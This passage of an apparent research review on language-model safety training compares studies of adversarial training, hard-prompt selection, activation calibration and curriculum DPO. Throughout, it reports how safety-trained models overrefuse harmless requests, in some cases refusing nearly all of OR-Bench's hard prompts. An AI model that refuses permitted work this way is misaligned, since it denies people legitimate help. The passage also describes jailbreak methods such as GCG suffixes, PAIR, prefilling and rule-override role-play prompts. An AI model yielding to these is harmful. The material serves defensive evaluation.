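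Howe and colleagues also trained models on a much weaker attack, which adds random tokens and keeps trying new ones until the model fails. This training cut GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but it helped larger models less. The earlier paper had reported the opposite, with GCG's success falling below 25% for models of more than 100 million parameters and staying near 70% or higher for smaller ones. The test attack may explain the disagreement, because the earlier paper ran GCG for only ten steps and the later one ran it for up to 128. Some of the protection that large models seemed to get from training on random suffixes may have worked only against a short search.

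### Training strength in text-scoring models

Chat models are hard to compare across many settings because someone has to judge their answers. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) avoids this by studying models that give each text a score. Retrievers and rerankers score passages by their relevance to a search query, and reward models score a chatbot's answers. An attack succeeds if, for example, it makes an irrelevant passage rank first, which can be checked without a judge.

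The training attacks were very weak, each making one change to a text, such as a typo or a token swap guided by the gradient. The test attacks could make up to 512 changes. The researchers trained each model at weak, medium and strong settings, but for most methods these settings changed how heavily the loss penalised a score that rose under attack, not the attack itself. The experiment therefore mainly shows what happens when a model learns more thoroughly from the same weak attack.

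Each test in the table uses the same kind of attack as in training. For edits and swaps, the table gives the average number of changes the attacker needed, with failed attacks counted as 512. For injection, which inserts an unrelated sentence, it gives the attack success rate.

| Model | Attack | No adversarial training | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Simple edits | 63 | 107 | 161 | 263 |
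| Reranker | Simple edits | 122 | 160 | 270 | 450 |
| Reward model | Simple edits | 98 | 156 | 256 | 408 |
| Retriever | Guided swaps | 16 | 17 | 18 | 22 |
| Reranker | Guided swaps | 62 | 146 | 178 | 188 |
| Reward model | Guided swaps | 94 | 119 | 258 | 382 |
| Retriever | Injection | 31.2% | 18.1% | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Reranker | Injection | 21.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Reward model | Injection | 2.3% | 0.35% | 0.03% | 0.02% |

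Stronger training against simple edits helped all three models a great deal. With guided swaps, the reward model improved at every setting, but the reranker gained little beyond the medium setting and the retriever hardly improved. Swaps succeeded against the retriever every time at every setting. With injection, the weak setting gave the reranker almost all the protection it got at any setting.

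The adversarially trained models stayed within 1.3 points of the original models on ordinary performance. The gap may be larger for chat models because, unlike scoring models, they can satisfy a safety objective by refusing too many requests.

Only PGD on the embeddings had settings that changed the attack itself, with a stronger setting meaning a larger radius. Tamber and colleagues tested the resulting models only against attacks on text. Fooling the reward model took 94 guided swaps without adversarial training, and 113, 123 and 132 as the radius grew. Training on the swaps themselves increased the number much more.

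They also measured how much the apparent protection depends on the attacker's budget. They ran two searches for edits that would fool the retriever with strong training against simple edits. The larger search could score 16 times as many candidate texts as the smaller one.

| Retriever | Success of smaller search (%) | Success of larger search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 72.2 | 99.7 |
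| Strong training on simple edits | 9.3 | 78.0 |

Tamber and colleagues take this as a warning that weak tests create a false sense of robustness, and running only the smaller search would indeed have been badly misleading. But the table also shows that training on single edits helped. The larger search did about as well against the trained retriever as the smaller one did against the original, so an attacker needed very roughly 16 times as much search to get the same success rate.

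### The same weakness or a new one

Whether protection carries over seems to depend on why the stronger attack is stronger. If it searches longer for the same flaw, training on a weaker version still helps, because the attacker has to search further than before. This fits the results for the retriever and for the longer GCG searches in Howe and colleagues' tests. Long suffixes may also exploit much the same flaw as short ones, which would explain why suffix length mattered so little for Mistral and Llama 3.

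If the stronger attack finds a flaw that the training attack never reached, the protection can be much weaker even at the same budget. R2D2's failure is one example, and Howe and colleagues found another by moving the GCG tokens without changing the search method. Larger models kept most of their protection when the tokens were 90% of the way through the prompt, but no size of model was reliably protected when they were at the start. These classifiers had apparently learned something narrow about the end of the prompt, since learning to disregard strange tokens in general would have protected them at the start too. The test at the start used only one random seed, but the result was similar across tasks.

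How much stronger the attack is than those used in training also matters. Most of the encouraging results come from tests that use two to six times the training length or number of steps. A determined attacker can easily exceed that, and a model that resists attacks at twice the training strength may fail at 16 times.

A trainer can find out which problem a model has by testing it with the training attack and a second search method at several budgets. If both succeed about equally often and improve together as the budget grows, the training attack is finding the right weaknesses but needs to be stronger. If the training attack almost always fails while the other method succeeds at the same budget, the trainer needs a different attack. OpenAI divided a set of attacks by strength for GPT-5.6, training on the weaker half and testing on the stronger half. This measures how well protection carries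 over to stronger attacks but doesn't identify the cause when it fails to.

One way to set attack strength per example is to give a prompt more search steps whenever the attack fails. This rule would suit a model whose remaining flaws are merely harder to find. On a model like R2D2, however, GCG fails on almost every prompt, so the rule would keep adding steps until it reached its cap. It would use the most computation on prompts that look safe, though another search method could still succeed on about a quarter of them.

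## What does training on the hardest prompts gain, and what does it cost in overrefusal?

A trainer can leave the attacks as they are and train on the prompts where they succeed most often, instead of strengthening the attacks that fail. This makes a model much harder to jailbreak, but it also causes overrefusal, where the model refuses harmless requests that resemble attacks. Most of the overrefusal comes from training on attacks alone, and adding harmless prompts that resemble attacks removes some of it. Choosing the hardest attacks lowers attack success a little further but increases overrefusal.

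### The harmful rate

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested the idea on two Llama chat models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. They took their attacks from WildJailbreak, a dataset that *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced. Its developers collected jailbreak tactics, such as role-play, that real users had tried, and had language models rewrite plain harmful requests using two to seven of these tactics.

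For each of 5,000 such prompts, Gupta and colleagues sampled 64 answers from the model and had three safety classifiers vote on every answer. The prompt's harmful rate is

$$hr(p)=\frac{\text{answers that at least two classifiers call harmful}}{64}$$

A prompt is eligible for training if $0<hr(p)<1$, because training needs both a failure to correct and a safe answer to learn from. For the 8B model, 2,607 prompts never drew an unsafe answer and five always did, leaving 2,388 eligible. The 3B model had 2,488 eligible prompts. The training target for each prompt is one of the model's own safe answers to it, picked at random, so nobody has to write a refusal.

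For the 8B model, the cutoff for the hardest half of the pool is a harmful rate of 0.094, or 6 harmful answers out of 64. A prompt at the cutoff gets one of its other 58 answers as its target. A "hard" prompt can therefore be one that the model already handles safely 91% of the time. About a third of the prompts in the hardest half had harmful rates below 20%.

The measurement is rough even with 64 answers per prompt. Six harmful answers out of 64 could come from a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 19%, so chance partly decides which prompts near the cutoff count as hard. A prompt with a true rate of 1% has a 53% chance of producing no harmful answers and dropping out of the pool. If the classifiers wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers, a prompt that never succeeds would have a 47% chance of getting in. These errors matter most at the easy end, where 39% of the prompts in the 8B model's easier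 half had exactly one harmful answer.

### Five training sets

Gupta and colleagues built five training sets for each model. Hard contains the eligible prompts ordered from highest to lowest harmful rate, and Random contains the same prompts in random order. They evaluated the models trained on these two sets halfway through training, when one had seen the hardest half of the pool and the other a random half. Control uses ordinary harmless prompts instead of attacks, to show the effect of fine-tuning by itself.

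Hard-Mixed and Random-Mixed alternate the attacks with harmless prompts that look like attacks, also from WildJailbreak. One of these is a question about bias against left-handed people, written in coded language with a claim that the model's earlier rules no longer apply. The helpful target for each harmless prompt is a non-refusal picked from four sampled answers. Hard-Mixed contains the same attacks as Hard, in the same order, so comparing the two shows the effect of adding the harmless prompts.

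The table's attack success rates (ASR) and refusal rates for attack-like harmless prompts come from WildJailbreak's test set. Refusal rates for ordinary prompts come from another dataset, WildGuardMix. All figures are percentages.

| Training set | 8B: ASR | 8B: attack-like prompts refused | 8B: ordinary prompts refused | 3B: ASR | 3B: attack-like prompts refused | 3B: ordinary prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
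| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Control | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 | 11.8 | 17.6 | 4.1 |
| Hard | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
| Random | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 | 0.9 | 91.4 | 43.5 |
| Control, double length | 13.6 | 30.5 | 5.5 | 15.7 | 15.2 | 3.9 |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |
| Random-Mixed | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 |

On the 8B model, training on the hardest half of the pool cut attack success from 11.5% to 2.1% but raised refusal of attack-like harmless prompts from 22.4% to 83.8%. Training on a random half had almost the same effect on both rates, so the difficulty of the attacks explains little of the overrefusal. In both cases every training prompt looked like an attack and nearly every target was presumably a refusal, so the model could learn to refuse without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

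Control raised refusal by 10 points on the 8B model, so fine-tuning alone explains a small part of the increase. On the 3B model, Control, which uses no attacks, also cut attack success from 20.1% to 11.8%, so some of that model's apparent gain in safety may come from fine-tuning in general.

### Adding harmless prompts that look like attacks

Mixing in the harmless prompts reduced the 8B model's overrefusal from 83.8% to 49.0% with hard attacks and from 78.6% to 30.0% with random ones. Attack success rose by 3.0 and 4.8 points, respectively. Most developers would probably accept that increase for so large a drop in overrefusal. But a developer who cares only about attack success would still choose attacks alone, so Gupta and colleagues go too far in calling the mixed sets "strictly better" trade-offs than the attack-only ones.

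The researchers also report that, after mixing, attack success rates on all three safety tests stayed well below those of the original models. On WildGuardMix's attacks, however, the 8B model's rate was 4.4% with Random-Mixed and 2.9% with Hard-Mixed, compared with 3.2% before any training. The double-length Control's rate was 5.0%, so fine-tuning probably weakened the model's existing defences slightly, with the attacks in the training set only partly making up for it.

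*WildTeaming at Scale*, an earlier paper, suggests that mixing can work much better than it did for Gupta and colleagues. The researchers trained a Llama 2 base model on 300,000 general examples plus WildJailbreak data. When that data included only attacks, the model refused 54.8% of attack-like harmless prompts. Adding harmless counterparts cut this to 2.8%, while attack success rose only from 1.0% to 2.5%. The training data had about 50,000 prompts of each kind, roughly 40 times as many as Gupta and colleagues used, so the newer study's remaining overrefusal may partly reflect too little data. The two studies also differ in their starting models, the source of their target answers and the judge that counted refusals.

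XSTest, the set of 250 safe prompts, did not reveal the problem in those experiments. The model trained on attacks alone refused 7.2% of those prompts, and the model also trained on the harmless counterparts refused 6.8%. XSTest's prompts are short and direct, so a model can answer them and still refuse any long prompt with a role-play setup.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why the harmless data has to resemble the harmful data. A harmful training prompt also contains innocent material, such as "can you help me" or a mention of a filing cabinet, and the model learns to associate all of it with refusing. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove only the harmful intent from each training prompt, so that a request to break into a filing cabinet became one about retrieving documents legally. A Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of these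 rewritten prompts before fine-tuning on the harmful prompts alone, and all of them afterward.

They then trained one model with 248 cleaned-up, matched prompts as the harmless half of the data, and another with about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The model trained on matched prompts refused 59.2% of OR-Bench's hard subset, while the Alpaca model refused 99.9%. Attacks using one set of harmful requests succeeded more often against the matched-prompt model, at 8.0% compared with 1.4%. The Alpaca model also refused 96% of school maths problems, which suggests that its training gave too little weight to the harmless examples, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of matching.

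A second experiment avoids that weakness by rewriting the matched prompts to be less and less like the originals. As similarity fell, refusal of ordinary chat prompts rose from 21.1% to 54.6% and then 60.3%, while attack success fell from 8.0% to about 4%. Closer matches therefore seem to make the model more helpful but slightly easier to attack.

### Whether hard selection improves the trade-off

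Choosing hard attacks has the clearest effect in the mixed sets. The 8B model trained on Hard-Mixed had an attack success rate of 5.1%, compared with 7.9% for Random-Mixed, but it refused 49.0% of attack-like harmless prompts, compared with 30.0%. The 3B model shows the same pattern. In the attack-only sets, attack success was so low for both versions of each model that the choice of prompts could hardly matter.

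Whether training on the hardest prompts is worthwhile depends on how many attack-like requests are harmful. If one in ten is harmful, the 8B Hard-Mixed model gives about three fewer harmful answers per 1,000 such requests than the Random-Mixed model, but refuses 171 more harmless requests.

A trainer could also lower attack success by using fewer harmless prompts, so hard selection is an improvement only if it causes less overrefusal than other ways of reaching the same attack success. The published figures allow a rough comparison with an operator who sends each request at random to either the Random model or the Random-Mixed model. If 58% of requests went to the Random model, the 8B pair would have an average attack success of 5.1%, the same as Hard-Mixed, and a refusal rate of 58%. Hard-Mixed refuses 49%, 9 points lower. The same calculation gives Hard-Mixed a 9-point advantage on the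 3B model.

That is some evidence that hard selection does more than move the model along the same trade-off. But on WildGuardMix's attacks and attack-like harmless prompts, the advantage shrinks to 3 points for the 8B model and 2 for the 3B model, and differences that small could be noise. The random pair is also a weak baseline, because a single model trained on random attacks with one harmless prompt for every two attacks might do better than switching between two models. Hu and colleagues varied the training settings of each method and compared the resulting curves of robustness and compliance. Gupta and colleagues would need a similar curve for each way of selecting attacks, with several mixing ratios and more than one random seed.

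They suggest that the easier attacks in the random half teach the model to make finer distinctions. A simpler explanation is that hard attacks provide more refusal training. When only one answer in 64 to a prompt is harmful, the model already almost always answers safely, so training on another safe answer changes little. Such prompts make up about a fifth of the 8B pool. A random half therefore provides less refusal training for the same number of harmless examples, as if the trainer had added extra harmless prompts to the hard half. If this explanation is right, changing the mixing ratio should reproduce most of the difference between Hard-Mixed and Random-Mixed.

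The hard prompts are also ordered from hardest to easiest, while the random ones have no order. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the choice of prompts, which is what Gupta and colleagues intend it to do. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports near-zero overrefusal with the opposite order, from easy to hard. Shuffling the hardest half would show whether order matters here.

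Comparing the hardest half of the pool with a random half understates the effect of selection, because the two sets share, on average, half their prompts. Comparing the hardest half with the easiest half would give a clearer contrast, but a trainer deciding whether to select prompts by difficulty needs the random baseline.

Gupta and colleagues measured difficulty only once, before training. The hardest half for the 8B model contains 1,194 attacks, enough for about 120 updates in batches of ten. By the end of the attack-only run, the model resists almost everything in the test set, so the original harmful rates no longer apply. An adaptive schedule would measure them again during training, but the first measurement already took 320,000 sampled answers and three verdicts on each. Re-scoring a few hundred prompts from time to time would need far fewer of both.

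The attacks also stayed fixed. More than half of the 5,000 prompts never succeeded against the 8B model and dropped out, but a better jailbreak might get a harmful answer to some of those requests. The tests used fixed prompts too, with no attacker searching for new jailbreaks against the trained models. Both models are small and from the Llama 3 family, so the size of the trade-off may differ for other models.

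### Calibration after latent training

Adding harmless prompts changes what the model learns. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, instead correct an overcautious model's activations while it is in use. Their method, LATPC, begins with a latent attack that needs no gradient search. They average the difference $d$ between the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and use a mask $m$ to keep the 30% of dimensions where that difference varies least. During training, the attack changes a harmful prompt's activations $h$ to

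$$\hat h = h - 0.6\,(m\odot d)$$

This makes the activations more like those of a harmless prompt, and the model learns to refuse anyway. Yi and colleagues update $d$ as the model changes, but use the same strength, 0.6, for every prompt.

Training a model to refuse when its activations look harmless is likely to cause overrefusal. In the researchers' plots for Llama 3, harmless requests that sound harmful lay close to ordinary harmless requests before training. After training, they lay between ordinary harmless requests and harmful ones.

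The calibration step uses a linear classifier at each layer, with weights $w$ and offset $b$, that separates harmful-sounding harmless prompts from ordinary ones. If it gives a prompt a probability above a low threshold $P_0$ of being the harmful-sounding kind, the method moves the activations just far enough to bring the probability down to the threshold:

$$\tilde h = h + \frac{\mathrm{logit}(P_0)-w^\top h-b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

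The classifier never learns what a truly harmful prompt looks like. A harmful prompt may also fall on the harmful-sounding side. Calibration will then move it towards the harmless side as well, which could undo some of the protection.

The table shows Yi and colleagues' results with and without calibration. Refusal rates are for 130 OR-Bench prompts, and the attack uses random search to refine a jailbreak template. All figures are percentages.

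| Model | Refusal, original model | Refusal, trained | Refusal, trained and calibrated | ASR, trained | ASR, trained and calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0 | 52.3 | 36.2 | 67.9 | 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.5 | 83.1 | 45.0 | 10.7 | 26.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 13.1 | 48.5 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Calibration reduced overrefusal on all three models by 15 to 38 points, but the calibrated models still refused at least twice as often as the originals. On Mistral, attack success more than doubled, as expected if calibration also shifts some harmful prompts. On Llama 3, attack success fell by 54 points, and there is no obvious reason a step designed to prevent refusals would stop attacks.

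Yi and colleagues claim a better balance between safety and overrefusal than other defences, but the evidence is mixed. Their main comparison lists the calibrated Llama 3 model's refusal rate as 26.2%, whereas in the text they describe calibration as lowering refusal by 16.1 points, which matches a rate of 36.2%. The lower figure would beat the 29.2% of ReFAT, an earlier method with a similar attack and no calibration, but the higher one would not. On Gemma, LATPC refused 33.1% of harmless prompts, more than the three other defences in the comparison, which refused 23.1% to 28.6%.

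With only 130 test prompts, each refusal rate has a standard error of about 4 points. The calibrator's harmful-sounding training prompts also came from OR-Bench, so the results don't show how well the calibrator works on other harmless requests. WildJailbreak's attack-like harmless prompts would be a harder test, because they look much less like its training examples.

Any method that edits activations also needs a check for garbled answers, because they would count as successes if only refusals were measured. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in Circuit Breakers, a defence that disrupts the activations behind harmful answers. On Llama 3, it appeared to cut refusal of harmless OR-Bench prompts by 49 points, but 77% of the model's answers were gibberish. In their own comparison, Yi and colleagues list Circuit Breakers as having the lowest overrefusal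 of any defence on Llama 3, even though they left out its attack success rates because its answers to jailbreaks were so often repetitive or meaningless. LATPC's scores on general knowledge tests held up, which makes widespread garbling less likely, but a direct count of garbled answers on OR-Bench would be better evidence.

### Personality statements instead of harmful prompts

Leaving harmful prompts out of training altogether may also avoid overrefusal. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained models on 66 statements based on personality questionnaires. They trained the models to agree with 45, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with the other 21, which describe traits like malice or flattery. The procedure is otherwise the same as in LAT, with the latent attack pushing the model towards the wrong response.

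The method protects a Llama 3 model surprisingly well for so little data. GCG's success rate fell from 27% to 0% and PAIR's from 25% to 3%, about the same as with LAT. The model's score on maths problems fell from 75.4% to 73.7%, compared with 45.8% after LAT. Le and colleagues report that utility fell by at most 0.9%, which doesn't match the drop in the maths score or the drop in the model's chat rating from 7.9 to 7.3 out of 10.

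The evidence on overrefusal is much less favourable. On OR-Bench's hard subset, the personality method refused 97.3% of the harmless prompts and LAT refused 99.6%. Le and colleagues describe this as "better calibration between safety and helpfulness". The difference is probably real, since the subset has more than 1,000 prompts. But the personality method answers only 27 of every 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with four for LAT, so neither model is much use to someone with a legitimate question about a sensitive subject.

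Le and colleagues give no refusal rate for the original model and don't specify which of their two Llama models they used in the comparison. Cui and colleagues measured 69.3% for the original Llama 3 8B and 87.4% for Llama 2 7B. These rates are high partly because Cui and colleagues built the hard subset from safe prompts that several leading models had refused. Even so, both kinds of latent training seem to have increased overrefusal. The size of the increase is uncertain because Cui and colleagues tested models without a system prompt, while Le and colleagues' LAT baseline used one that tells the model to be safe. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, system prompts of that kind raised overrefusal in all four models tested.

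This overrefusal did not show up in a test of ordinary requests, where the personality-trained Llama 3 model scored 99%, the same as the original. The high refusal rate also shows that a model can learn to refuse harmless requests without seeing a harmful one in training. In a follow-up, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model represents personality traits and harm in partly the same way. If so, training on the traits could strengthen its response to anything that sounds harmful, including the harmless questions in OR-Bench. Adding harmless requests that sound harmful to the 66 statements would be an easy way to test whether the method can keep its protection without refusing almost all such requests.

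## Does moving from easy to hard examples help?

A trainer can use examples of every difficulty, moving from easy to hard, instead of selecting the hardest prompts as Gupta and colleagues did. This seems to make safety training more effective. The strongest evidence comes from *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, in which Sandeep Kumar, Virginia Smith and Chhavi Yadav tested a method called Staged-Competence. Models trained this way gave far fewer harmful answers than models trained on the same data in random order. But the method also changes how often a model sees each example and how far it can move from its starting point, so the order may explain only part of the improvement.

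### Preference training and the reference model

Staged-Competence builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. In safety training, one answer in each pair is safe ($y^+$) and the other is unsafe ($y^-$). DPO makes the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one. It measures the change against a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before training. The loss for one pair is

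$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta h),\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference, and $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. As in CAPO, $h$ measures how much training has raised the odds of the safe answer over the unsafe one.

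The reference limits how far the model moves. Each pair pushes the model with a strength proportional to $\sigma(-\beta h)$, which falls as $h$ grows. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the setting in the study, the push is at 50% of its maximum when $h$ is 0, 12% when $h$ is 20, and less than 1% when $h$ is 50. A larger $\beta$ makes the push fade sooner, which keeps the model closer to the reference. If the trainer replaces the reference with the current model, $h$ returns to zero for every pair, so the push returns to 50% and the model can move as far again.

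### How Staged-Competence orders the examples

The method first scores every pair. Before any safety training, the model writes one answer to the prompt, and a small encoder turns that answer and the two answers in the pair into vectors. The score is the similarity of the model's answer to the safe answer minus its similarity to the unsafe one. If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.5, the score is 0.3 and the pair counts as easy. If they are 0.4 and 0.7, the score is −0.3 and the pair counts as hard.

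The trainer then sorts the pairs from easy to hard and splits them into three equal buckets, with one stage of training for each. Within a stage, the model doesn't see the whole bucket at once. At step $t$ of $T$, it trains only on pairs from the easiest share $c(t)$ of the bucket:

$$c(t)=\sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T}+c_0^2}$$

With a starting share $c_0$ of 0.1, the pool holds 10% of the bucket at first, 51% after a quarter of the steps, 71% after half and 100% at the end. Kumar and colleagues used 0.01, which makes little difference after the first few steps. The pool's growth keeps slowing so that the model has time to learn from each new group of harder pairs. At the end of each stage, the current model becomes the reference model for the next stage.

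The growing pool also makes the model see easy pairs more often, because they are available for longer. Let $d$ be a pair's rank within its bucket, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. If $c_0$ is negligible and the trainer draws evenly from the pool, a stage with as many draws as five passes through the bucket uses each pair about $10(1-d)$ times. The easiest pair is used about ten times and the middle one about five times, while the hardest tenth of the bucket gets only about 1% of all draws. Staged-Competence is therefore partly a way of training less on the hardest pairs in each bucket.

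### Results on three models

Kumar and colleagues built their training data from two public sets of human preferences. In one set, 82% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because annotators had only marked the safer of two answers. In the other, 87% of the rejected answers were safe. The researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, which reduced 92,840 pairs to 10,931, and used about 7,400 of these for training. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B from which other developers had removed the safety training. Before Kumar and colleagues trained them, these versions gave harmful answers to between 73% and 94% of the requests in three outside benchmarks.

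The average harmful answer rate on those benchmarks fell to 23.5% with standard DPO and 9.9% with Staged-Competence. Across five kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate was 37.4% for standard DPO and 20.9% for Staged-Competence. The researchers made the GCG suffixes on the original safety-trained models and reused them. Three other attacks, including PAIR, searched for weaknesses in each trained model directly, so the protection isn't only due to suffixes failing to transfer. One of the three, a random search for suffixes, succeeded against Yi 38.3% of the time after standard DPO and 5.8% after Staged-Competence. PAIR's success rate on Llama 3 hardly changed.

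The reported rates of harmful answers are probably too low. The researchers checked their automated judge on 200 answers and found that 13 of the 100 it had called safe were harmful. If the judge missed the same share among the trained models' answers, the true benchmark rates would be about 33.2% for standard DPO and 21.5% for Staged-Competence, and the gap between them would shrink only from 13.6 points to 11.7. The real error may be smaller, because the sample included answers from models with no safety training.

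Kumar and colleagues also report that the gain was largest for kinds of harm that were rare in the training data. The harmful answer rate fell from 29.7% to 7.5% for rare categories and from 16.5% to 4.4% for common ones. The drop in percentage points was larger for rare categories, but the relative drop was about three-quarters for both.

The effect on Qwen is large but unstable. In a separate single run with about 18% more training data, Staged-Competence reached a harmful answer rate of 4.0%, compared with an average of 13.3% in the main experiment. With half of that run's training data, the rate rose to 46.0%, worse than standard DPO on the full data (32.9%).

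Safety training reduced the models' general ability only slightly. Compared with standard DPO, MMLU scores fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Llama 3 lost 3.2 points and the other two models improved slightly.

Overrefusal on XSTest was 0.3% for Llama 3, 0% for Qwen and 1.1% for Yi. These low rates are reassuring for short, direct questions, but XSTest missed most of the overrefusal that training on WildJailbreak's attacks caused, and it may have missed some here too. On benchmark prompts that a labelling model classed as "other or not clearly harmful", the share of answers judged harmful fell from 51.8% to 32.1%. A refusal counts as a success on these prompts even if the request was reasonable, so some of that improvement may be overrefusal.

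### Order, repetition or distance

To find out which parts of the method matter, Kumar and colleagues compared it with three simpler curricula that use the same difficulty scores. The table gives the average harmful answer rate on the three outside benchmarks.

| Method | Order of examples | Reference updates | Llama 3 (%) | Qwen3 (%) | Yi 1.5 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Random | No | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 | 23.5 |
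| Sequential | Easy to hard | No | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 |
| Sqrt-Competence | One growing pool | No | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 | 13.9 |
| Curri-DPO | Three buckets, shuffled | Yes | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 19.1 |
| Staged-Competence | Three buckets, growing pool in each | Yes | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 9.9 |

Curri-DPO adapts DPO, a method for making models more helpful. In *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*, Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024) ranked several answers to each prompt and trained first on the pairs that differed most in quality. They report gains of up to 7.5% over standard DPO, but their baseline used only one pair per prompt, so the extra pairs may explain some of the gain.

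Sequential isolates the effect of order, and it lowered the average rate by about four points. On one benchmark, Llama 3's rate fell from 15.6% to 8.5%. The rate varied by no more than about a point between training runs, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. But the researchers didn't test going from hard to easy, so it isn't clear that starting with easy examples is what helped.

The growing pool looks like the most valuable part of the curriculum only because of its results on Qwen. Averaged over Llama 3 and Yi alone, the three simpler curricula are almost level, at 11.8% for Sequential and 11.5% for both Sqrt-Competence and Curri-DPO. The pool's effect could also come from how often it repeats each pair. Applied to the whole dataset, the pool gives the easiest third of the pairs 56% of the draws and the hardest third only 11%. If many of the hardest pairs are mislabelled or otherwise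 unhelpful, seeing them less often would help in any order. A run that used each pair just as often but in random order would separate the effect of order from that of repetition.

Staged-Competence beats Sqrt-Competence by another four points, but we can't attribute the gain to the reference updates it adds alone. It also gives each bucket a full stage, which raises the hardest third's share of the draws from 11% to 33%.

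Several results suggest that the updates let the models move further from their starting point. The average gap in log-probability between safe and unsafe answers grew to about 2.5 times the gap under standard DPO, jumping each time the reference changed. Yi's answers got slightly worse when each stage lasted five passes, so the researchers cut its stages to four. They interpret the wider gap as greater confidence in telling safe answers from unsafe ones, but letting the models move further from their starting point would also widen it.

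They also found that Staged-Competence makes harmful answers less likely well beyond the first few words, but this doesn't show that the curriculum was responsible. The change probably does help against prefilling, where the attacker has already written those first few words. On Qwen, prefilling succeeded 60.0% of the time after standard DPO and 23.5% after Staged-Competence.

Updating the reference model can help even without a curriculum. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) either blended the current model into the reference at every step or replaced the reference at fixed intervals. Their models could move further from the starting model before the quality of their answers declined. But updating too often made results worse. With a small Pythia model, replacing the reference every 512 steps beat standard DPO in 41.8%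 of comparisons and lost in 34.2%, while replacing it every 64 steps won 29.6% and lost 51.0%.

Despite the extra freedom, Gorbatovski and colleagues found no significant robustness to jailbreaks with any of their methods, and one of the two attacks they tried succeeded every time. The models were apparently trained on general preference data, so this doesn't rule out a benefit when the data is about safety.

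Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *sDPO*, trained a 10.7-billion-parameter model on successive chunks of data and updated the reference model after each one. With random chunks, its average score on four general benchmarks was 72.56, compared with 72.67 for standard DPO. With the easier chunk first, it was 74.31. The random-chunk control, which is missing from the Staged-Competence study, suggests that the updates did little without easy-to-hard ordering. However, the easy and hard chunks came from different datasets, so the gain may come from the order of the datasets rather than difficulty. About two-thirds of the gain came from a single benchmark, and none of the four measures resistance to attack.

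A trainer can also directly loosen the constraint that keeps the model close to the reference model by lowering $\beta$. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that this generally improved ordinary chat performance until the constraint became too weak. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that lowering $\beta$ can't match the effect of updating the reference model. The Staged-Competence study kept $\beta$ at 0.1 throughout, so it doesn't show how much a lower value would improve safety under standard DPO.

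### Other tests of ordering

The closest support from elsewhere in safety training concerns reward models, which score answers and guide later training. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on pairs of answers labelled by another AI, then used them to train chat models to be harmless. For a small Gemma model, a GPT-4o judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 83% of the time when the pairs came in the usual random order. Sorting such pairs from easy to hard raised this to between 86% and 90%, depending on how they measured difficulty. Their full method reached 92%, but it also adds deliberately easy pairs. It did better than versions that reversed or shuffled the stages.

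Two other safety projects use a curriculum but offer little evidence on whether its order helps. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *MrGuard*, trained a multilingual safety classifier first on prompts that keep their meaning well when translated into English, then on prompts with more local slang and references. It easily beat other classifiers, but those had different training data and often no reasoning step. Reddy Shada (2025), in *A Hierarchical Two-Stage Adversarial Training Framework for Defending LLMs Against Jailbreak Attacks*, used a curriculum within adversarial training itself, starting with gradient-based attacks on the tokens and then moving to rewritten prompts. Attack success fell on every model, but the comparisons were with other kinds of defence, so they can't show what the curriculum contributed.

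Outside safety, the results conflict. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) reversed the easy-to-hard order of preference training for a model that describes images. The model's hallucination score worsened from 10.0 after the first stage to 12.3 at the end, while the easy-to-hard version improved steadily. But *RankPO* (2025), which matches candidates to jobs, got its best results by fine-tuning on easy and hard examples together. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) cites earlier work in which sorting preference data by prompt length or attention scores brought no clear benefit, and argues that a curriculum can help if the measure of difficulty is sound.

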